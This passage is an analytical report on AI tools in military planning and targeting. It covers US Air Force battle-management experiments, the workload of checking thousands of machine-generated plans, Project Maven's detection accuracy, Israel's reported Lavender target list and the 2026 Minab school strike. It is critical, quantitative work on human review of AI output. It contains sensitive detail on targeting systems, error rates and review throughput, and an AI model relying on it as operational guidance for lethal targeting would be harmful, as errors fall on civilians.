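Faults this common are fairly easy to find. If a fault affects one plan in five, a random sample of 20 plans will include at least one faulty plan 99 percent of the time, although a reviewer still has to recognise the fault. But a shared fault also makes a long list of options less useful, because if all ten plans for a target fail to account for cloud, the commander has no real choice among them.

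### DASH-3: 97 percent against 48 percent

The third sprint, in September 2025, tested complete courses of action. Six companies and a military software team took part, with battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose home base was damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a Navy vessel that had lost power.

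In the official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Ohlund reports that the AI tools produced plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several caveats in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

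Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of missiles, jammers and their chances of success. People often forgot or misremembered these details, while the best AI tools kept all of them. The company with the winning tool had also standardised the data beforehand, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

A war would also bring stress and unfamiliar problems, so their presence doesn't make the comparison unfair. Software that stores every missile's range could be very useful to an exhausted staff. The clean data is a bigger concern, because wartime reports arrive late and contradict each other, and a company may not have time to tidy them first. In a war, people would also have the real systems they trained on, so the gap could be considerably smaller than 49 points.

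The 97 percent figure is for the best tool, and the Air Force didn't publish the other tools' results or how many plans it scored. Choosing the best of six scores tends to exaggerate how good the winner is, especially if each score rests on few plans. If all six companies' tools produced valid plans 90 percent of the time and evaluators scored 30 plans from each, there would be about a 70 percent chance that at least one tool got 29 or more right, which is 97 percent. With hundreds of plans per tool, luck would matter much less.

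The 48 percent figure is the share of the crews' plans that were viable, so it doesn't mean that they failed on half the problems. If a crew writes three plans for a problem and each independently has a 48 percent chance of being viable, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one is. The crew would still have to pick a viable one. The number of problems that ended with a viable plan would be a more informative measure of both people and machines.

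According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force evaluated the plans itself. It has not published its full method, and the published accounts leave out who the evaluators were, what "viable" meant and whether the evaluators knew which plans came from a machine. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strict the standard was. Nobody carried out the plans to see if they worked, so the evaluation relied on expert opinion, a weaker test than the biopsies and cancer registry used in the Swedish screening trial.

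A viable plan may also need more work before anyone can use it. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the AI's plans "80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

DASH-3 also seems to have barely tested the weakness found in DASH-2. Because the simulation was limited, organisers introduced weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. That tests whether a crew can respond to a closure, but not whether software accounts for clouds that would block a weapon's sensor. Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations, which are outputs that an AI makes up. This is little evidence about subtle errors, because a plan can fail without containing anything invented.

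The largest gap in the results is how well people perform with the tools, since the published comparison covers only the best machine and people alone. A solicitation for the sprint, reproduced by BidNet Direct, includes among its main questions how accurate the human-machine team's decisions are and how many opportunities the team misses. In the research that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people working with a machine that was better than them usually did worse than the machine by itself, so a crew using the winning tool might well score below 97 percent.

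### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three steps in a larger event called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH. In each simulation, tools from different companies handled different steps, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Space Force personnel worked alongside the air battle managers.

The main published result is one participant's estimate. In Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia says one tasking took the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could finish five or six in that time, or about one every ten minutes. The tools in DASH-3 generated a plan in under a minute, so people's own work may now take up most of those ten minutes, though the tasks were not the same. A week of practice may also have made the team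 faster.

Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that the data analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions. Henley reports that the plans' quality rose in the second week, but gives no figures for validity.

Validity matters more when tools work in sequence, because a wrong choice of target or weapon can spoil the plan built on it. If each of three steps is right 97 percent of the time and errors are independent, all three will be right 91 percent of the time. That falls to 73 percent if each step is right 90 percent of the time, and to 34 percent if each is right 70 percent of the time. With 97 percent accuracy per step, all 13 battle-management decisions will be right 67 percent of the time. A person who checks between steps can stop an error from spreading, but those checks take time.

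The Air Force held another DASH event in July 2026. The solicitation, summarised in G2Xchange's *Call 02 DASH* (2026), asked for tools to help position and supply forces by finding gaps, weighing trade-offs and assessing possible counter-moves. The official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, published in September, describes software that measured each run in real time but reports no results for speed or accuracy.

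Ohlund says in that account that the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic but will make validity harder to score. Experts may agree that an infrared weapon won't work through cloud but disagree about whether it is wise to leave a base undefended for six hours.

### The work of checking 6,000 plans

In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per check, one person would need 100 hours to review 6,000 solutions. Keeping up with one tool would take at least 100 reviewers, and more to prevent a queue. One minute is probably too short, since people took over five minutes to write each plan and subtle errors are slow to find.

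Checking the AI's plans can cancel most of the gain in speed. In Claude's example, the AI wrote ten plans in eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to write three. If a person spends a minute checking each of the AI's plans, the whole process takes just over ten minutes, only 1.6 times as fast as people working without the AI. If the person checks just one plan, the process takes 68 seconds and is 14 times as fast. The time saved depends mostly on how many plans the staff check.

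The table shows what different validity rates would mean for 6,000 plans spread evenly over 20 problems. The last two columns assume that a person reviews one plan chosen at random and wrongly rejects 10 percent of sound plans.

| Valid plans | Faulty plans in 6,000 | Faulty plans per problem, out of 300 | Approved plans that are valid, if the reviewer catches 90% of faulty ones | Approved plans that are valid, if the reviewer catches 50% |
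|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,800 | 90 | 95% | 81% |
| 90% | 600 | 30 | 99% | 94% |
| 97% | 180 | 9 | 99.7% | 98% |

When only 70 percent of a tool's plans are sound, the quality of the review makes a large difference. If the reviewer misses half of the faulty plans, nearly one approved plan in five will fail. Review matters less when 97 percent of the plans are sound, but the reviewer may also check them less carefully.

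Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the machines could rank their recommendations by how well they suited the commander's intent and the situation. If the staff review only the top three plans for each of the 20 problems, they have 60 to check instead of 6,000, and one person can do that in an hour.

Ranking also gives the machine more influence over the decision. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a future in which the computer makes all the recommendations, then sorts and ranks them, and a person makes some final decisions. Ohlund calls this having a human on the loop. Under the definitions used for weapons, the human is still in the loop, because nothing happens without approval. But a person who is shown only three of 300 plans can't choose any of the others, and may never learn that one of them was better.

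Ranking makes the chosen plan safer if the machine scores sound plans higher than flawed ones. If its scores are unrelated to validity, the top plans will fail as often as the rest, which means on about 6 of the 20 problems for a tool whose plans are valid 70 percent of the time.

Ranking can also move faulty plans to the top of the list. Suppose a tool favours plans that need few supporting aircraft but has no weather data. It might score a plan with an infrared weapon highly because the plan needs less support, even though clouds will make it fail. The 97 percent tool would produce an average of nine faulty plans per problem, enough to fill the top three places. An average over all the plans would not show this. It would be more informative for the Air Force to publish how often the top-ranked plan was viable.

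Filtering means rejecting plans that break a rule, such as a limit on fuel or range. Suppose a filter removes 90 percent of the faulty plans and 10 percent of the valid ones. If 70 percent of 6,000 plans are valid, the filter leaves 3,780 valid plans and 180 faulty ones. Of the remaining plans, 95 percent are valid, but reviewing them all would still take 66 hours. The faults that get through will often be ones nobody thought to write a rule for, so they may be harder for people to find too.

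A simulation can catch some problems that simple rules miss. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype that takes a squad's planned route from a widely used planning system and plays it out in a simulated village. This could show a leader how long a movement will take. But the first version leaves out weather, vehicles, artillery and aircraft, and can't represent soldiers going ahead to scout, so it would miss the kind of mistake Claude described.

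Corbett also wants the system to generate plans through reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn rewards, here for killing enemies and keeping friendly soldiers alive. A small unit needs results within six hours, but this training can take days or weeks. Computers are easier to add than trained officers, so if automatic checks become fast enough, they could handle much of the volume of plans.

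Testing a tool thoroughly before use could also reduce the need to check every plan, but it is hard to know how well the results will apply in the field. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and found that AI agents weaken the assumptions behind them. An agent may consult different sources in the field than it did in the test, and an agent that keeps a memory changes with use. This matters beyond DASH because in June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to present options to commanders, and promised to test it rigorously.

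Richard and colleagues conclude that existing evidence can't support broad claims about such systems, but that narrower claims are possible as test methods mature. For a planning tool, a narrow claim might cover strikes with listed weapons, in clear weather, planned from data in the format the testers used. A staff could then check those plans more quickly and spend more of its limited review time on other plans.

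## Target recommendation in Project Maven and Israel's Lavender before 2026

In the Air Force's sprints, the simulation supplied the objects that battle managers had to deal with. In a war, people must first find those objects, and the United States and Israel have both used software to help. Project Maven, an American programme, uses computer vision to find things such as vehicles in satellite and drone images. Its software then manages the steps from detection to strike. Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly scored people in Gaza on how closely they resembled militants.

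An analyst can tell from an image whether Maven has found a tank or a lorry. Checking a name from Lavender requires going through the intelligence about the man, because an image rarely shows whether someone belongs to an armed group.

### From drone video to a map of targets

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, set up the Maven team in 2017 and put a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, in charge. The team's first job was to search drone video. To explain why the Pentagon wanted this, Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, gives the example of five people who watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*).

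Cukor also wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot, take its coordinates and target it. Google, an early contractor, left the project in 2018 after its staff protested. Cukor took the idea to the data-analysis company Palantir, and the result was the Maven Smart System.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The system gathers data from many sensors, runs detection algorithms on the images and highlights possible targets for analysts. It then passes the strike request to the commander who decides and to the unit that fires, and later stores the damage assessment. *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (OODA Loop, 2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which a program scanned satellite pictures and proposed a decommissioned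 tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

Much of the time Maven saves does not depend on the AI's accuracy. Artillery staffs previously had no easy access to satellite images and handled requests to fire manually. A program that fixed both problems would make them faster even if its algorithms detected no targets. Figures for how much Maven speeds up a headquarters are therefore poor evidence of how well it identifies targets.

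### The work of 2,000 people

Probasco reports that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues' paper on the West Point cadets cites this work as evidence of a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but the hundredfold difference Probasco describes is in staff.

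The comparison is hard to interpret because Probasco doesn't give the data behind it, such as how many targets each cell handled in a day or how many were wrong. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the corps was shooting at practice targets. Software company engineers also worked beside the soldiers, and it is unclear whether the 20 people counted include them. The real reduction in staff could be much smaller than a hundredfold and still be very large.

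Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. Split among 20 people, that is 50 decisions an hour each, or 72 seconds per decision if one person handles each case and does nothing else. If two people have to look at every case, each has 36 seconds. A person may be able to recognise a tank in an open field in that time, but cannot find out who is inside a building.

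Probasco presented the 1,000 decisions as a goal in 2024. A year later, the head of the agency that runs Maven said the system could already reach it, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). GZERO Media (2026) reports lower figures from Manson, who says the system could handle about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. Manson also warns that people are losing the ability to cross-check as the process speeds up. This concern became more pressing when the United States used Maven against Iran in 2026.

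### How well Maven detects objects

The most detailed public figures come from Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on AI targeting. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he described a test in October 2021 in which the AI alone scored 44 percent and human analysts alone about 85 percent. When the analysts used the AI to find where to look, they scored more than 95 percent. The work took about an hour instead of more than 320 minutes, because the analysts no longer had to search 700 square kilometres of images.

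It is unclear what the percentages measure. If they are the share of real objects found, an analyst who looked only where the AI pointed could find at most 44 percent. To reach 95 percent, the analysts must have searched elsewhere too, or the AI must have raised more alerts than it did alone. The magazine uses the word "precision", which normally means the share of reported objects that are real. In that case, an analyst working from the AI's alerts could get from 44 to 95 percent by confirming every real object it highlighted and rejecting 23 out of 24 false ones. But precision would leave out every real object that the AI failed to highlight, and an analyst who had stopped searching the whole area would probably miss those too.

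Under either reading, an aid that did badly alone seems to have helped people who were already good at the task. It scored far below the 70 percent below which laboratory aids tended to do harm. The analysts had an hour, could see the images for themselves and probably had no second task, unlike the students flying simulated drones.

In later published tests, Maven was about 60 percent accurate and the corps's analysts were 84 percent accurate. The software does worse in unfamiliar conditions. Airwars reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder it, and that its accuracy can fall below 30 percent in deserts where the weather changes the landscape abruptly. When the corps began helping Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms weren't adapted to snow or tanks. According to Manson, staff collected more satellite images and got companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, and the software then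 began finding Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv.

Soldiers in the exercises also noticed when changing weather made an algorithm worse, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. This is good use of an imperfect aid, but it depends on people noticing the decline. That is fairly easy when the software labels an obvious lorry as a tank, but harder when it stops highlighting some of the tanks, especially if people no longer search the rest of the image.

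### Why accuracy falls on new data

A different, experimental US Air Force algorithm failed more severely. The Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Major General Daniel Simpson's account. The algorithm did well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, the algorithm was right perhaps 25 percent of the time.

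The 90 percent figure was the algorithm's own confidence in its answers to the new data, though people often retell it as the system's accuracy before conditions changed. An operator who believed the figure would have expected nine in ten detections to be right, when only one in four was.

Accuracy drops like this because a detection algorithm learns which visual patterns go with which label in its training pictures, not what a missile is. A missile seen from an angle may appear as a long shape with a shadow to one side. From above, the shadow may almost disappear, and several missiles parked together may form a pattern that was in none of the training pictures. Test pictures often come from the same collection as the training pictures, with the same sensor, angle and weather, so a high test score may only show that the algorithm works on similar pictures.

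Confidence can stay high because many such programs score how well an image fits each category they were trained on, then convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. One category will still score highest for an unfamiliar image, and it may score much higher than the others. A commander who asks to see only detections with at least 90 percent confidence may therefore still see this kind of error.

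A small test on the new data would have exposed the problem. An algorithm that is right 25 percent of the time has less than a one in a thousand chance of getting at least eight of ten pictures right. But it is hard to find ten pictures from the new sensor whose contents someone already knows. Car companies can photograph pedestrians from every angle, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are scarce. Developers increasingly supplement them with artificial pictures generated from real ones. The artificial pictures help only if they resemble what the sensor will record in a war.

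### Strikes in Somalia after Maven arrived

In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) looks to Somalia for evidence of what happens to civilians when a military uses the software, which a detection rate from an exercise doesn't show. American forces began using Maven there, at Baledogle airbase, in December 2017. Developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country, so the software should have been better suited to its landscape than to most others. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

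Shabibi's analysis for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, compares the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Airwars collects local reports of alleged American strikes and grades the quality of those reports. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the main counts, and the deaths per strike in the table are calculated from those counts.

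| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 deaths came from the higher toll per strike. This second part is less certain, because one in seven of the earlier 64 strikes is only about nine strikes, and a change from one in seven to one in five could easily be chance.

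Other changes could explain both increases. In March 2017 President Trump's administration designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reports that American forces in such areas no longer had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. The rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes under both strict and loose rules. Splitting that period at March 2017 would give a fairer comparison, though each part would contain few strikes.

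The larger obstacle is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. In a version of the analysis for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a reasonable answer to claims that it did, but the same figures can't show that Maven increased harm, because one would expect more strikes both from a tool built to find more targets and from looser rules.

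Even the number of civilian deaths is disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions since 2007 have killed 91 to 167 civilians, counting only deaths confirmed by US forces or supported by reporting that Airwars grades as fair, while US forces have confirmed five. A military that accepts so few of the reported deaths has little data of its own for measuring an algorithm's errors.

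A correct detection can still lead to an attack on the wrong people, as may have happened in Syria in 2019. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, a man named Barakat, said he and two friends were riding home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, which a test of object detection would count as a success, but the people in it were wrongly treated as enemies.

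Investigators have also struggled to learn whether AI contributed to a particular strike. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The chief technology officer of US Central Command had said that Maven helped identify targets for that night's strikes. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described. Without a record of which targets the software identified, nobody can work out how often it was wrong.

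### Lavender's 37,000 names

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call. It drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, according to a copy on Progressive Hub. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants, and people with high scores became potential targets. At one point the list reportedly had as many as 37,000 names. Fortune could not verify the account because the officers were anonymous.

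The officers said the army knew the system was only 90 percent accurate in identifying militants. They also said that early in the war, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. According to the passage quoted by Longreads (2024), they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. One officer said of this work, "I had zero added-value as a human".

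The Israeli military denied much of this. On the day the story appeared, it said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" (The Washington Times, 2024). Its statement in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) describes Lavender as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The military also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently, according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. A few days later, a spokesman defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets (UPI, 2024).

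These accounts are partly compatible. A database that combines several sources and ranks people by the result could fit both descriptions, and the military may have had a rule requiring independent examination that officers didn't follow in the first weeks of the war. The accounts directly conflict on how much checking took place. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the military seems to have used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but accepts that outsiders can't fully test the reported claims without access to the systems.

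Kahn and colleagues later questioned the 20-second account. In a footnote citing 2024 reporting by Dwoskin, they call the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". They argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. The footnote is a brief aside in a paper on another subject, and it doesn't settle the matter, because commanders could have both accepted a certain error rate and let officers approve names within seconds. The calculations below therefore apply only if the reported figures are correct.

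### What 90 percent would mean

If the 90 percent figure is the share of people on the list who were militants, 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. The military did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of deaths.

The figure can't be the system's specificity, the share of harmless people it did not flag. Gaza had about two million people, and a system that wrongly flagged 10 percent of the harmless ones would have listed nearly 200,000 of them. Even if it scored only adults, about half the population, the list would have been far longer than 37,000. The published account of how the army got the figure also fits the first meaning. According to Ynetnews, an intelligence unit checked a random sample of the system's predictions and concluded that it was 90 percent accurate, and the military then approved its extensive use.

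If the unit checked 300 names and found 270 correct, the true share would probably lie between 86 and 93 percent, which means 2,600 to 5,100 wrong names. The choice of evidence matters more than this margin of error. If the checkers relied on the same intelligence files as the software, they would have repeated some of its mistakes, and the true error rate would be higher than 10 percent. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Lavender's training data reportedly included some civil defence workers. If developers labelled these workers as militants, the software would have learned to give people like them high scores.

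An average also doesn't show how accuracy varies within the list. Lowering the score needed to get onto the list adds people who are less likely to be militants. If the 10,000 highest-scoring people were militants 98 percent of the time and the whole list averaged 90 percent, the other 27,000 would be militants only 87 percent of the time. The lower-scoring people most need careful review, but the officers told Abraham that they spent only seconds on each name because the list was so long and most people on it were so unimportant.

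### What a reviewer can check in 20 seconds

At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. Ten officers could finish in 21 hours each.

Such a check would remove few errors. If the armed group has only male fighters, confirming that each target is male removes only the women listed by mistake. Suppose one in ten of the 3,700 wrong names belonged to a woman. The check would remove 370 of them and leave 3,330 men, raising the share of correct names from 90 to 90.9 percent. To establish that a man is a civil defence worker and not a fighter, an officer would have to read the intelligence about him or find a source that the software didn't use. Twenty seconds is too short for either, so by the definition of review time used for the radar post, the officers were not reviewing the machine's output.

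A fuller review would have taken much more work, but it was possible. At half an hour per name, 37,000 names take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working ten hours a day could finish in under three weeks. The military could also have started with the names it meant to attack first. Deciding whether to attack a man on a list doesn't usually have to happen within seconds, as responding to an incoming missile does. The Conversation describes a related system, reportedly called Where's Daddy?, that alerted the military when people on the list came home, often to their families. If that is right, analysts sometimes had time to check the evidence between the approval of a name and the strike.

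### Who chose the error rate

When software ranks people, someone still has to decide how high a score makes a person a target and how many mistakes are acceptable. In Abraham's account, the intelligence unit measured the system's error rate, and the military knew that rate when it approved the system. Kahn and colleagues also attribute the decision to commanders. The two accounts disagree about how officers reviewed the names, but in both, people are responsible for the error rate.

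Under the threshold rule from the radar example, a strike based only on a name with a 90 percent chance of being right makes sense only if killing the wrong man is at most nine times as bad as leaving a militant alone. At 87 percent, it must be less than seven times as bad. Even this calculation is too generous to the strike, because it leaves out everyone near the target. A strike on a correctly identified militant at home may also kill his family, yet it would still count as a success in the 90 percent figure.

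Demand for more targets may have influenced the choice. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews said that superiors were always pressing for more. A few years earlier, the head of an Israeli intelligence unit had published a book under a pseudonym that described people as a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Raising the required score would have shortened the list, and more thorough reviews would have slowed approvals. Even at 98 percent accuracy, a list of the same length would have had 740 wrong names.

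## The 2026 Iran campaign and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air and missile campaign against Iran. The US military called its part Operation Epic Fury. This was the first war in which American forces used AI to select targets on a large scale, according to press reports cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. On the first morning, American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American intelligence records still listed the building as a military site.

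Officials and journalists disagree about how much AI contributed to the mistake. The Pentagon investigated but had not published its findings by late October, so most of the inside information comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### Maven, Claude and the people who approved strikes

Maven combined intelligence from many sources, identified possible targets and ranked them by priority, as Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, explains in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language account of Bloomberg's reporting, puts the number of sources at more than 150. Maven also helped choose the weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). The system therefore helped with two of the three decisions that the Air Force had tested separately in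 its first sprints.

Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's large language model, did in the campaign. Brennan calls it an additional reasoning layer inside Maven. According to The Decoder, it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets, and instead works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. These accounts could both be true if officers turned those points of interest into targets. Some retellings may also have confused the number of targets Claude suggested with the number American forces struck, which was about the same. Without examples of its output, outsiders can't tell whether Claude mostly summarised intelligence, ranked known sites or proposed new ones.

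People formally made the decision to strike, so by the definitions used for weapons, a human was in the loop. Under American doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike a target and has to distinguish military objects from civilian ones. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command, which ran the campaign. According to *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, he acknowledged using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and insisted that humans approved the Minab strike.

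Cooper also said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. A program can search and combine files that quickly, but a person needs longer than that to find out whether a building is still in military use.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. That is an average of one every 86 seconds on the first day and about one every four minutes overall.

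The 86-second interval between strikes measures throughput, not how long people spent reviewing each target. Review time depends on how many people work in parallel and how early they start. A hundred teams working around the clock could spend nearly two and a half hours on each of 1,000 targets and still finish in a day. Staffs also prepare many fixed targets, such as bases, long before a war. The compound in Minab had been in the database for well over ten years, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

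The totals show how much work a given standard of review would take. Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours of staff time. At an hour each, it would take 1,000 hours, or 100 analysts working ten hours each. A military that chooses when to start a war can do this work beforehand. Over the 38 days, the average was 342 targets a day, so an hour on each would have occupied about 34 analysts working ten-hour days. The software probably did not limit the pace, since Maven could reportedly handle 5,000 targets a day.

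*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, published in September 2026, that drew on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. The investigation found that an order for an extensive opening assault had left staff with far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. With Maven, they built and vetted proposed target lists in minutes instead of hours.

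Ten minutes spent on a list works out to a minute per target if the list has ten targets, but six seconds if it has 100. Staff may also have examined some targets more carefully before or after compiling the list. The summaries of Bloomberg's work don't give the length of the lists or the time spent on any further examination, so the review time for a typical target is unknown.

### Threat warnings for aircrews

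AI also helped protect American aircrews. According to Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, it cut the time needed to get intelligence about threats to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers 270 to 400 kilometres in 20 to 30 minutes, but less than 700 metres in three seconds. Warnings that once reached a crew after they had flown past a missile battery could now reach them before they came within its range.

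Speed matters more for cockpit warnings than for choosing targets, because a false warning usually does little harm. The crew may change course and waste some fuel, but without a warning they could die. Under the threshold rule from the radar example, crews should act on a warning even when it is much more likely to be false than true. An analyst probably can't check a message in the two or three seconds it takes to reach the cockpit, but a crew that wrongly turns away can turn back.

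The Washington Institute gives no figures for false or missed warnings, and too many false warnings could lead crews to ignore the system. Much of the benefit may also come from faster delivery of intelligence that people or older sensors had already produced. If so, the improvement is real but is not evidence that AI recognises threats accurately.

### The strike on the school

At least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and a pharmacy next to it, killing at least 157 people and wounding at least 95, according to Airwars (2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other death tolls range from about 150 to 180.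 The missiles struck when the school was full, on a Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian school week, according to Ynetnews' *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike*.

The error in the Minab strike was the choice of target. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the attackers used highly accurate guided weapons and that these did not malfunction. Video released by Iranian state media appeared to show American Tomahawk cruise missiles hitting the compound, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

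AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) records that President Trump at first blamed Iran. By 11 March a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had pointed to the United States, and an American official confirmed this to The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). As of June the US government had not officially admitted harming civilians, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

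Satellite images show that the school building was once part of the base and was later walled off. The Post's analysis found that the wall had been there since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. NPR dated the wall to between 2013 and 2016. According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, an image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings by 2018. The Post noted that the school might still have had ties to the Guard's navy, but such ties would not make a building full of pupils a military target.

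### How the old label survived

What happened inside the military is less certain, because the accounts come from unnamed officials and often from one news outlet's summary of another. Gizmodo cited New York Times reporting that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school as a target and passed the label to Central Command. In March, investigators did not yet fully understand how the wrong information had been passed on.

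At least one analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. The tool was not linked to the official database that the military uses to develop targets. People reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised long-standing deficiencies.

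Old images are only a partial explanation. The New York Times reported that the military used seven-year-old imagery, which would date it to about 2019. If a commercial satellite image already showed a playground in 2018, an image from 2019 should have shown one too, unless it was much less clear. Someone may have used the image only to find the building's coordinates, without asking what the building was, in which case a newer image would not have helped.

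CNN reported that the military had ignored intelligence warnings before the strike. According to The New Arab's summary, analysts could not update all of the information before the attacks began, and officials knew within days that old intelligence had caused the mistake. If so, the people preparing the campaign knew that some entries needed updating, even if nobody had singled out the school.

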